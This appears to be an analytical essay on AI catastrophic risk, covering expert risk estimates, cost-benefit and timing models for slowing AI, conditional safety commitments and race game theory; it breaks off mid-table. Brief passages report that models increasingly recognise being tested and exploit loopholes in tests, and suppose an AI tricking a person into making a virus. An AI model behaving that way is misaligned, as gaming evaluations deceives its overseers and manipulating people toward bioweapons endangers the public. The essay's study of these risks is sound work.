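*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 and got much higher figures for the near future. Without new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, which could mean over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of a major harm event by 2031 at no more than one in four, even though 50 deaths would be enough to qualify. The risks surely overlap, and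 some, such as unemployment, could cost $100 billion without any single event, but the gap is still a reason not to combine a probability from one study with a severity from another.

### Individual estimates and step-by-step reasoning

Prominent individuals give higher numbers for worse outcomes. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites an estimate of about 50%, with no timeframe, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It also cites a reported estimate of 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Williams's estimate assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so planners can't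 treat it as the overall chance of extinction.

AI models give estimates similar to those of researchers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed 241 models from 33 developers using the AI Impacts question. Such models learn from text in which people discuss the same estimates, so the similarity adds little evidence.

Forecasters can also estimate the chance of a disaster, as they can for a sudden acceleration, by multiplying the chances of the steps that lead to it. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, argues that making a deadly virus takes many steps in the right order, and that one mistake ruins the result. If there were five steps, a forecaster who gave each a 50% chance would get 3% overall, and one who gave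 each 80% would get 33%.

However, a chain of steps covers only one route to disaster, and usually only one attempt. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thinks an AI system could trick a person into making the virus, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggests it could use an automated laboratory. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 46%. Attempts by the same system would probably fail for the same reasons, so the true figure would be lower, but multiplying the steps once could still badly underestimate the risk.

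### How much to spend on reducing the risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) turns such probabilities into a budget. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person.

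His model has a single extinction risk that comes at the end of a decade. Society spends a share x of its income in each of the ten years to reduce it, and the remaining risk is

δ(x) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × e^(−αx)]

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, which Jones sets at 1%, and φ is the share of that risk spending can remove, which he sets at one half. He assumes that spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, which makes α about 6.93.

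Society then weighs lost consumption against the value of surviving. A 40-year-old will have fewer years left in a decade, so Jones reduces the value of a life to $7.5 million. After he discounts this by 1% a year, it equals about 122 years of present consumption per person, which is V in the next equation. He also assumes that each extra sacrifice hurts more than the last, and he gives future generations no weight. The best x satisfies

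e^(αx) = α × φ × δ₀ × V × (1 − x)²

With these numbers the equation becomes e^(6.93x) = 4.2 × (1 − x)², which gives x = 15.8%. Society would spend that share of GDP every year for ten years and lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random inputs, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs, though in 33.1% of them it was zero.

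The March 2025 version of the model appears to mix units. It uses ten years of spending to calculate how far the risk falls, but seems to count only one year of lost consumption. Spending 15.8% for ten years would cost each person about 1.6 years of consumption, or $88,000, while lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $25,000 at $7.5 million a life. Counting all ten years of lost consumption cuts the 4.2 to about 0.42. The equation then has no positive solution, because the first dollar of spending buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. The right-hand column below includes this correction.

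| Case | Jones's equation | Counting all ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 0% |
| Risk of 1% (baseline) | 15.8% | 0% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0% |
| Risk of 1%, but money can remove only a fifth of it | 5.9% | 0% |
| Risk of 1%, with some weight on future people | 29.5% | About 5% |
| Risk of 10% | About 40% | About 16% |

With the correction, spending on this scale is worthwhile only if the risk is at least a little over 2%. At 10%, the median in the researcher survey, the recommended spending in the model is again about 16% of GDP. But the survey question had no ten-year limit and also covered outcomes in which people survive. The policy therefore depends heavily on where the true risk falls within the range of published estimates.

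Jones's simpler arithmetic about the value of a life doesn't have this problem, and it provides good support for cheap measures. A measure that costs 0.1% of one year's GDP, or about $85 per person, is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of extinction by about one in 90,000. Building the tools for a slowdown might well be worth the cost by this standard, but a slowdown itself would also have to be worth the delay to AI's benefits.

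Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk society should accept. In their baseline, AI raises economic growth to 30% a year, and society values benefits 3% less for each year they are delayed. They conclude that developing such AI is worthwhile only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%. If nobody can stop development, they find that society should pay at least 10% of its consumption every year to eliminate the risk, even if the risk is at the low end of experts' estimates. Actual safety spending would reduce the risk by an uncertain amount, so 10% is closer to an upper limit on spending than a recommended budget.

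### Estimates without a track record

A more basic objection is that the probabilities may be noise. Nobody can check a forecaster's record on human extinction, and success at forecasting other events may not carry over. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Even Geoffrey Hinton, who considers a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", admits that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

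This is a good reason to distrust small differences between estimates, but not to use zero, which is also an estimate without a track record. Under deep uncertainty, when people can't agree on the probabilities or even on the right model, a planner can look for the point at which a decision would change. Suppose a $10 billion safeguard would cut the third generation's chance of failure by a quarter. With a possible loss of $10 trillion, the safeguard is worth buying if the chance of failure is above 0.4%. People who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 10% can then agree to buy it.

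The method works less well when people disagree about whether a measure helps at all. Some signatories of the July statement fear that a badly designed slowdown could increase the danger. If a policy is equally likely to raise or lower the risk by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero, however high the stakes.

Forecasters can also build a partial record on smaller events. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect reported cybercrime losses for 2026 to be $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, and the FBI's figures will show how close they came. Accurate forecasts would be modest evidence that these experts can also judge larger disasters, since the decades of data available on cybercrime have no equivalent for extinction.

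### Fanaticism

Expected value can also lead to absurd conclusions when probabilities are tiny. Suppose someone claims that the third generation has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a loss worth a trillion trillion dollars, perhaps because it would prevent vast numbers of future lives. The expected loss is $1 trillion, five times the total from everything else in the example. Someone else could reverse the result by inventing an equally remote chance that slowing down would cause an even bigger loss, so the calculation is no guide to action. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for letting such remote possibilities decide everything.

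The usual case for AI risk doesn't depend on probabilities this small. Most of the disputed estimates are between 0.1% and 50%, and governments routinely act on risks at the lower end of that range. A planner can also keep tiny probabilities from dominating the calculation by counting only the lives of people alive today. At $10 million each, 8.3 billion lives are worth $83 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction has an expected cost of only $83,000, while a 1% chance still has an expected cost of $830 trillion.

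In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley defend this approach for democratic governments. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes than governments now spend. Longtermists give great weight to the effects of present actions on the far future. Shulman and Thornley object to one prominent longtermist argument because it implies that governments should reduce existential risk even if people alive now must make extreme sacrifices.

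A simpler solution is to ignore every probability below some threshold, but this can miss small risks that add up to a serious one. If a regulator disregarded risks below one in a million, a developer could release 1,000 systems that each had a 0.9-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. The regulator would ignore each one, although together they would carry a risk of about one in 1,100.

### When the danger doesn't go away

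The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think existential risk is very high should often value reducing it less. Suppose every century humanity survives has the same value and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected number of future centuries is then (1 − r) ÷ r. At a risk of 20% per century, that number is 4, and removing this century's risk entirely would raise it to 5. At a risk of 1%, it is 99, and removing this century's risk would raise it to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, but it takes a cut of 20 percentage points in the first and one point in the second, so each point of reduction is worth one-twentieth as much when the risk is 20%.

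The argument assumes that the danger continues. If this century's risk is 20% and the risk in every later century is 0.1%, removing one percentage point now is worth ten centuries. So anyone who claims that preventing an AI catastrophe has enormous value needs a reason to expect much safer times afterwards. That expectation can also count against pacing. Jones describes work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who suggest that humanity may be in such a "time of perils" and that the best policy may be to get through it sooner by speeding up growth.

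Thorstad's argument has much less force when the calculation counts only people alive today. If every decade brought a 10% chance of some other fatal disaster, someone with 30 years left to live could still expect about 26, so saving them from an AI catastrophe would lose only about a seventh of its value. The argument matters more for choosing between safety measures. Preventing a failure of the second generation of AI is worth less if the third is likely to cause a similar disaster soon afterwards, so a safeguard that works only once is worth less than one that developers can keep using.

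## Deciding whether to coordinate now or wait

High expected stakes make a problem important, but they don't determine when to act on it. If waiting a year would do little harm and people would learn a lot in that time, waiting could be the better choice, even for someone who expects an AI catastrophe to be extremely damaging. Anyone arguing for starting now also has to show that waiting has a downside, either because some damage is irreversible or a later start would be too late.

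### Option value

Economists have studied this trade-off in decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a wilderness that could not be restored once developed. If people will later learn more about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it for now has extra value, because they can still act on what they learn.

Suppose building on a valley is worth $60 million. Preserving it is worth either $100 million or nothing, with equal probability, and surveyors will find out which within a year. A planner who has to decide today should build, because preserving is worth only $50 million on average. A planner who can wait will preserve the valley if it turns out to be valuable and build if it doesn't, which is worth $80 million on average. If the year's delay costs $5 million, waiting is still worth $15 million more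 than building today.

The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the example, it is $20 million, because a planner who waited a year and learned nothing would then build and end up with $55 million instead of $75 million. The $15 million is the Dixit–Pindyck option value, which is net of what the planner gives up by waiting. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) shows exactly how the two values are related.

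Both sides of the AI debate can use this reasoning. For people who want to slow down, training a much more capable system is like building on the valley, because nobody can undo a catastrophe or recall a model once its developer has published the parameters. But the OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. If a slowdown delays a cure, for example, the deaths in the meantime can't be undone.

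A planner has to ask whether acting too early or waiting too long would be the worse mistake, and which would be harder to correct. Extinction is irreversible, while a legislature can repeal a bad law, though with difficulty. Option value most clearly supports measures that leave both courses open, such as the tools the July statement requests, because having a way to slow down doesn't oblige anyone to use it. But Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use a badly designed mechanism to slow every company except one it favours.

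### Whether waiting brings better evidence

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often can't anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Early on, a government could easily change the technology's course but doesn't know what to change. By the time it knows, companies and their customers depend on the technology as it is.

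The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

Waiting has option value only if it produces useful evidence, which isn't guaranteed. Bengio and colleagues report that testing models before release has become harder because models more often recognise that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Developers learned a great deal from the Hugging Face breach, which did little harm, but the next informative failure may not be so small.

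*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that early precautions are more likely to be counterproductive, but rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm could be severe. It proposes working on some risks now and deferring others until there is more evidence about the capabilities involved. This works only if safety research advances fast enough for people to foresee each deferred risk before it arrives, which would be much harder during an intelligence explosion.

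### How long institutions take

Suppose that governments need two years to negotiate an agreement, and that the best models have a time horizon of 16 hours when the talks begin. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will be 64 times as long by the end of the talks, and models will complete projects that take a person about six months. If it doubles every seven months, it will be about 11 times as long, and models will complete projects that take a person about a month. In either case, the negotiators would have to write terms for systems that nobody had tested when the talks began.

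Amodei says Congress can take several years to act, and he worries that governments' recent steps are at least a year behind the technology. Chan and colleagues note that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can also take years to establish. They conclude that governments should prepare now and put those preparations into effect as evidence emerges.

Some measures take less time. A company can postpone a training run by itself, as Anthropic did in November. Laws, agreements between rivals, and ways of checking that everyone complies take longer, so the argument for starting early applies mainly to them.

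### A rule for when to start

These considerations fit into a simple rule. Preparing now pays if

p × d × L > C

Starting preparations now is worthwhile if p × d × L is greater than C. Here p is the chance that the world will need the preparations before they could be ready if started later, d is how much they would then reduce the probability of failure, L is the loss from a failure, and C is the extra cost of starting now instead of later. If p is 0.3, d is one percentage point and L is $10 trillion, the benefit is 0.3 × 0.01 × $10 trillion = $30 billion, so starting now is worthwhile if the extra cost is less than $30 billion.

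It is easy to set p too high. Suppose the tools take two years to build, and the alternative to starting now is to start in a year.

| When the world needs the tools | Chance | If work starts now | If work starts in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within two years | 20% | Too late | Too late |
| In the third year | 30% | In time | Too late |
| Later or never | 50% | In time | In time |

The starting date matters only if the need arises in the third year, so p is 0.3. Someone who expects events to move faster might give an 80% chance to the first two years and 10% to the third. Then p would be 0.1, and the benefit of an early start would fall to $10 billion. Very short timelines can therefore weaken the case for elaborate tools that take years to build and strengthen the case for crude measures that companies could adopt within months.

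Suppose starting now costs an extra $10 billion. The next table changes one assumption at a time. All the figures are invented except the size of the botnet damage.

| Change | Benefit of starting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | $30 billion | Start now |
| The chance that a year's wait matters is 5% | $5 billion | Wait |
| The tools cut the probability of failure by only 0.2 points | $6 billion | Wait |
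| The loss is $500 billion, roughly Amodei's botnet | $1.5 billion | Wait |
| There is a one-in-three chance that the tools raise the risk by a point instead | $10 billion | Neither |

C should include the option value of waiting. If a planner will build the tools eventually, the cost of starting early is what a later start would save, for instance by avoiding work on tools that turn out to be useless, rather than the full cost of the tools.

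A slowdown is harder to justify than the tools because it also delays AI's benefits. With the same p and a loss of $10 trillion, a slowdown that cost $500 billion would have to cut the probability of failure by about 17 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the loss were the death of everyone alive, valued at $10 million a life, a cut of about 0.002 percentage points would be enough. People who disagree about slowing down may therefore agree about the timing but be assuming different disasters.

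### Rules that come too early

The 2023 pause letter is a useful case to study in hindsight. The Future of Life Institute asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and use the time to develop shared safety protocols, but the leading companies carried on.

Amodei supports a slowdown now but not in 2023. He argues that 2023 models couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or hacking, so studying them to learn about the alignment of later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks present models are so informative that an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the rule, he believes d was close to zero in 2023 and is large now.

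This is a good argument against having stopped training in 2023, but a much weaker one against having prepared. Researchers could have spent those three years working out how to verify a slowdown, and they didn't need better models for much of that work. The tools the July statement asks for might then already exist.

Amodei's account of 2023 and 2024 gives more support to waiting. Anthropic could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but not what form the risk would take or how best to test for it. A law written then could easily have imposed pointless requirements while missing the main dangers. The company therefore supported transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results, so that lawmakers could aim later rules at risks they understood better. Amodei now wants binding rules modelled on aircraft regulation, under which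 outsiders would have to test models and the government could block unsafe ones.

A premature pause, or even a premature call for one, can also make a later pause harder. Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), describes two ways this could happen. People might decide that an early pause was pointless and refuse to repeat it. Or they might ignore the calls for a pause, see no catastrophe, and stop believing the people who warned them. The 2023 letter doesn't seem to have had a lasting effect of this kind among AI developers, since more than a thousand of them signed a statement about pacing three years later.

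Amodei says the models of 2023 were too primitive to be worth slowing down for, but someone in 2028 could say the same about the models of 2026. Amodei's best reply is that AI research is already speeding up, so there may be little time to study the better models when they arrive.

### The cost of delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that developing superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like playing Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people die every day and a well-behaved superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

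At that rate, 62 million people die in a year, or about 0.75% of everyone alive. If AI would have prevented all of those deaths, a one-year delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to prevent as many deaths as it allowed. If AI would have prevented only a tenth of them, a reduction of 0.075 points would be enough.

Bostrom counts years of life instead of deaths, and only for people alive today. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice is to launch superintelligence now or never, launching it gives people more expected years as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33%.

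His next model lets people wait while safety work reduces the risk. Its solution amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to

P = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + s)

Here m₀ is the present death rate (1 in 40 per year), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and s is how fast safety work reduces the risk. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, s is about 0.105 and P is about 19%. The waiting times in the next table come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the formula gives the last column.

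| Remaining risk removed each year | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% | Launch once the risk is down to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

A long wait is unnecessary when safety work is fast, because most of it gets done quickly. If the work is very slow, waiting usually achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. The results also depend on other assumptions. For example, if people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years in the case with 1% progress and a 50% starting risk.

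The choice of whose lives to count matters even more. If a planner cares only about humanity's long-term survival, other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and a successful launch would end those dangers, the same reasoning gives a wait of about 29 years instead of 8 months. This assumes that the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, which would bring it to about 0.9% at launch. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) also weighed the risk of launching against the background risk to humanity, and was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. Bostrom says that his paper leaves out important factors and doesn't by itself support any policy.

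He then allows the speed of safety work to vary. Researchers should learn fastest just after they have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because they can study the system itself. In this version it is often best to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. His reading fits Bostrom's advice to reach that point quickly, but not the advice to pause before full deployment.

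Bostrom and Amodei agree that a slowdown is more useful once researchers have informative systems to study, but Amodei thinks we already have them. Bostrom's advice also depends on developers being able to stop at the last moment, when the reward for continuing is largest. He notes that a leading company could use its lead to take extra precautions, but that present leads last only a few months. A longer pause would need an agreement prepared in advance. His model therefore counts against slowing down early but gives some support to building the tools for coordination early.

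### Computing power that accumulates during a pause

Bostrom also raises the objection that a pause could make later progress more dangerous. If developers stop training larger models while chips and algorithms keep improving, they can make a sudden leap when the pause ends.

Suppose the computing power available for one training run grows fourfold each year, and developers agree to a two-year freeze on the size of training runs. When the freeze ends, they can train a model with 16 times as much computing power as the last one. Without the freeze, they would have reached that scale gradually, with two years to find problems in the intermediate models. Better algorithms discovered during the freeze would make the jump in capability even larger.

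However, the developers in this example only catch up with where they would have been without the freeze, and for two years their models are weaker. Society loses the experience of living with the intermediate models but gains two years for safety research and other preparations. The freeze is worth having if those preparations do more good than the lost experience would have done. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training, which would make the leap smaller.

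The objection is weaker against pacing than against a complete stop. If developers double the size of their training runs each year, after two years they will have the capacity for runs four times as large, compared with 16 times as large after a freeze. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limits on how much capabilities can increase within a given period, and a government could raise such a limit in steps. The danger is greatest if an agreement collapses, because every developer could then use its spare capacity at once. Planners should count this risk against any slowdown that the parties may not be able to maintain.

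### Commitments that depend on a trigger

Developers can also make promises that take effect only if a stated capability appears. For example, a company might promise to stop training if its model can take over a well-defended computer network and the company can't yet prevent the model's theft. People who disagree about timelines can all accept such an if-then commitment, because those who expect the capability never to appear also expect never to have to act on it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests that such triggers may ease the evidence dilemma.

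For example, suppose the next model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A slowdown would cost $150 billion and prevent $1 trillion of expected damage if the model is dangerous. Slowing down without testing the model first isn't worthwhile, because the expected benefit is only $100 billion, less than the cost. Now suppose a test detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. A company that slows down only after a positive test does so 17% of the time, at an expected cost of about $26 billion, and prevents $80 billion of expected damage.

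The trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the response. Suppose models become dangerous at a time horizon of 16 hours, the horizon doubles every four months, and the parties start negotiating only when a model reaches the trigger. If the negotiation takes two years, the trigger has to be at 15 minutes, a level that models had passed by the end of 2024. If the parties have already settled everything and need only a month to act, the trigger can be at about 13 hours. A conditional commitment therefore lets the parties postpone the slowdown, but they still have to design it in advance.

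Twelve AI companies have already made such commitments in published safety frameworks, which describe how they will respond to dangerous capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often relied on words that can't be measured, such as "severe". Most frameworks said only that the company "may consider" major steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate".

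Vague wording can remove most of a commitment's value. In the example, a company that uses it to explain away three out of four positive tests prevents $20 billion of expected damage instead of $80 billion. The company will also be most tempted to do this when the model is most valuable. Several companies judge their risks relative to what competitors do, so one company's lower standard can give others a reason to lower theirs.

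A precise threshold can also fail if the company is free to rewrite it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of the frameworks and found that 75% of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own accounts didn't clearly identify 64% of material changes, and didn't mention 30% even in general terms. Weakened commitments went unannounced 70% of the time, compared with 52% for strengthened ones. Zhu counted a commitment that changed in both directions as weakened, and used AI models for the first round of classification and for the reliability checks, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the changes affected some of the most important promises, such as the pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped in 2026.

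*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe the party making it will uphold. The paper is about promises between countries, but the definition also fits rival companies. If a company can quietly withdraw its promise to pause, its competitors have little reason to rely on that promise when deciding whether to pause themselves.

Companies need some freedom to revise their frameworks, since thresholds chosen on thin evidence will sometimes be wrong. Zhu recommends that the law require companies to list every change they make. California already makes large developers publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, but a justification can leave out individual changes. It would also help if weaker terms took effect only a year after a company announced them. The company could still correct a mistaken threshold, but it couldn't move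 the threshold just as its newest model was about to cross it.

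## Modelling how developers respond when the stakes rise

According to premise 4, no party will slow down alone. In the prisoner's dilemma between companies A and B, each company had only two options, and the prize and losses were fixed. A model of how developers would respond to rising stakes must let them choose how careful to be and allow the prize and losses to grow.

### A race between teams that can cut corners

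*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the usual starting point. It models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by taking fewer precautions.

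Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard it would be to build AI. Suppose every team chooses the same safety level, s, and one of them considers lowering its own by a tiny amount, ε.

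- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains ε × se/μ.
- It had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(en)

with a maximum of 1. Four teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2 choose a safety level of 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. With only two teams, or with half the enmity, they would choose complete safety.

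### Letting the prize and the loss grow

Armstrong and colleagues fix the values of success and disaster, so their formula can't show what happens when the stakes rise. The following extension is not in their paper. Let success be worth W to the team that achieves it, and let a disaster cost every team D, whoever causes it. Winning instead of losing is now worth seW, because a team suffers D in a disaster whether or not it built the AI. Cutting safety by ε puts both the prize and D at risk, so it costs ε(W + D)/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

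s = (μ/en) × (1 + D/W)

again with a maximum of 1. Safety depends on the ratio of D to W and not on the size of either. The table uses four teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, with money in billions of dollars.

| Case | W | D | Safety | Expected loss to each team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 50 | 0.75 | 12.5 |
| Both grow tenfold | 1,000 | 500 | 0.75 | 125 |
| Only the prize grows tenfold | 1,000 | 50 | 0.525 | 23.75 |
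| Only the loss grows tenfold | 100 | 500 | 1 | 0 |

When the prize and the loss both grow tenfold, the teams take exactly the same precautions as before, so the expected loss also grows tenfold. Severity has risen and the probability of failure hasn't fallen, as premise 3 predicts. When only the prize grows, a disaster becomes nearly twice as likely but no worse. When only the loss grows, the teams become completely safe, though a D equal to W would have been enough.

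To predict that developers will become more careful as failures get worse, one has to show that their own losses will grow faster than the prize. That seems doubtful for a company, since it can't lose much more than it is worth, and its worth depends largely on the prize that investors expect it to win. The people who run it may see things differently if they think a disaster could kill them.

Losses that fall on outsiders never enter the formula. If a disaster also cost the rest of the world $5 trillion, the teams at the starting point would still choose 0.75, and outsiders would face an expected loss of $1.25 trillion. Liability can change this. If the team that caused the disaster had to pay outsiders L, the same reasoning would give

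s = [L + μ(W + D + L)/n] ÷ (eW + L)

A liability of $20 billion would raise safety from 0.75 to 0.875, and $50 billion would raise it to 1. Adding $20 billion to the shared loss D would raise safety only to 0.85. Liability has a larger effect because only the winner pays it, which makes winning less attractive. But it only works up to the amount the company can pay.

### Why companies might go too fast

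*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a more detailed model to separate the effect of the commercial prize from that of the shared danger. The model follows three companies from the point at which AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point at which it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Going faster improves its odds of winning the prize but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any company would wipe out the future profits of all three.

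Gan asks how much another month's delay must reduce cumulative hazard before a company will accept the delay. Cumulative hazard is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period.

| Reason not to delay | Reduction in hazard needed to outweigh it |
|---|---|
| The company prefers to get its profits sooner | 0.25% |
| It ignores the danger to the other two companies | 0.5% |
| It could lose the prize | 7.5% |
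| All three together | About 8.3% |

If the three companies acted together, they would count the danger to all of them, and one of them would win the prize in any case. They would therefore accept a month's delay to reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 0.25%. In the model, racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while coordinating companies take 69 months with a 6% chance.

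The two racing figures, the 18 months and the 75%, are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan then chose the strength of the contest so that the model would reproduce that race. The model adds a comparison between causes, but the result depends on the order in which they are removed. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the coordinated result. If each company is first made to count all the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The contest's average share across the two orders is about 65%, or 44% if the race starts with a 25% chance of catastrophe.

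The model also supports premise 3. If safety research became 25% more productive and companies kept to their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But companies would find racing less dangerous and would race harder, which would cancel about a quarter of the safety gain and leave the chance at 66%.

If the prize grew tenfold and the rest of each company's value stayed the same, the required reduction in Gan's equations would rise from 8.3% to about 14%. The companies would then put all their computing power into capability research, except the 5% that the model reserves for safety. They would finish in 14.6 months, with an 81% chance of catastrophe. If the rest of their value also grew tenfold, their behaviour wouldn't change, as in the simpler model. Gan's model also leaves out losses to anyone except the companies.

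More competitors increase the risk in both models. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies and 81% with four. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting an industry into more firms moves resources towards speed. The paper also finds that above a certain market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though achieving it has a negative expected value.

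### When the race becomes a stag hunt

In an assurance game, each developer would rather do whatever the other does. The game is also called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them could leave to catch a hare. The claim that rising stakes will lead rivals to cooperate often depends on those stakes turning a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

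Higher stakes don't automatically turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In the game between companies A and B, a bigger loss from racing would end the dilemma without ever producing a stag hunt, because each company that races adds the same loss whatever the other does.

The game is a stag hunt only if a company's racing does less additional harm when its rival is already racing. This is plausible if a single disaster would ruin everyone. Suppose one racer causes each company an expected loss of 6, and a second racer adds nothing to that loss. The prize is still worth 10, and each cell lists A's result first.

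| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 5, 5 | −6, 4 |
| A races | 4, −6 | −1, −1 |

If B paces, A gets 5 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets −6 by pacing and −1 by racing. There are now two equilibria, one where both developers pace and one where both race, and both do much better in the first.

More realistically, a second racer adds some danger. Suppose each racer has an independent probability q of causing a disaster that costs both companies D. A company that starts racing then adds qD to its expected loss if its rival is pacing, but only q(1 − q)D if its rival is racing. In either case, it gains an extra half of the prize, worth 5. If q is 20%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when D is below 25 and a stag hunt when D is between 25 and about 31. Above 31, each company prefers to pace whatever the other does. If q is 60%, the game is a stag hunt over a much wider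 range of D, from about 8 to 21. Doubling the prize would double all these boundaries.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find the same sequence for two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. They measure the harm from losing control, C, relative to the value of a safe win. Their formulas give the following results for two equally capable states when the winner takes everything and small advantages matter a lot.

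| Cost of losing control, C | What the states do |
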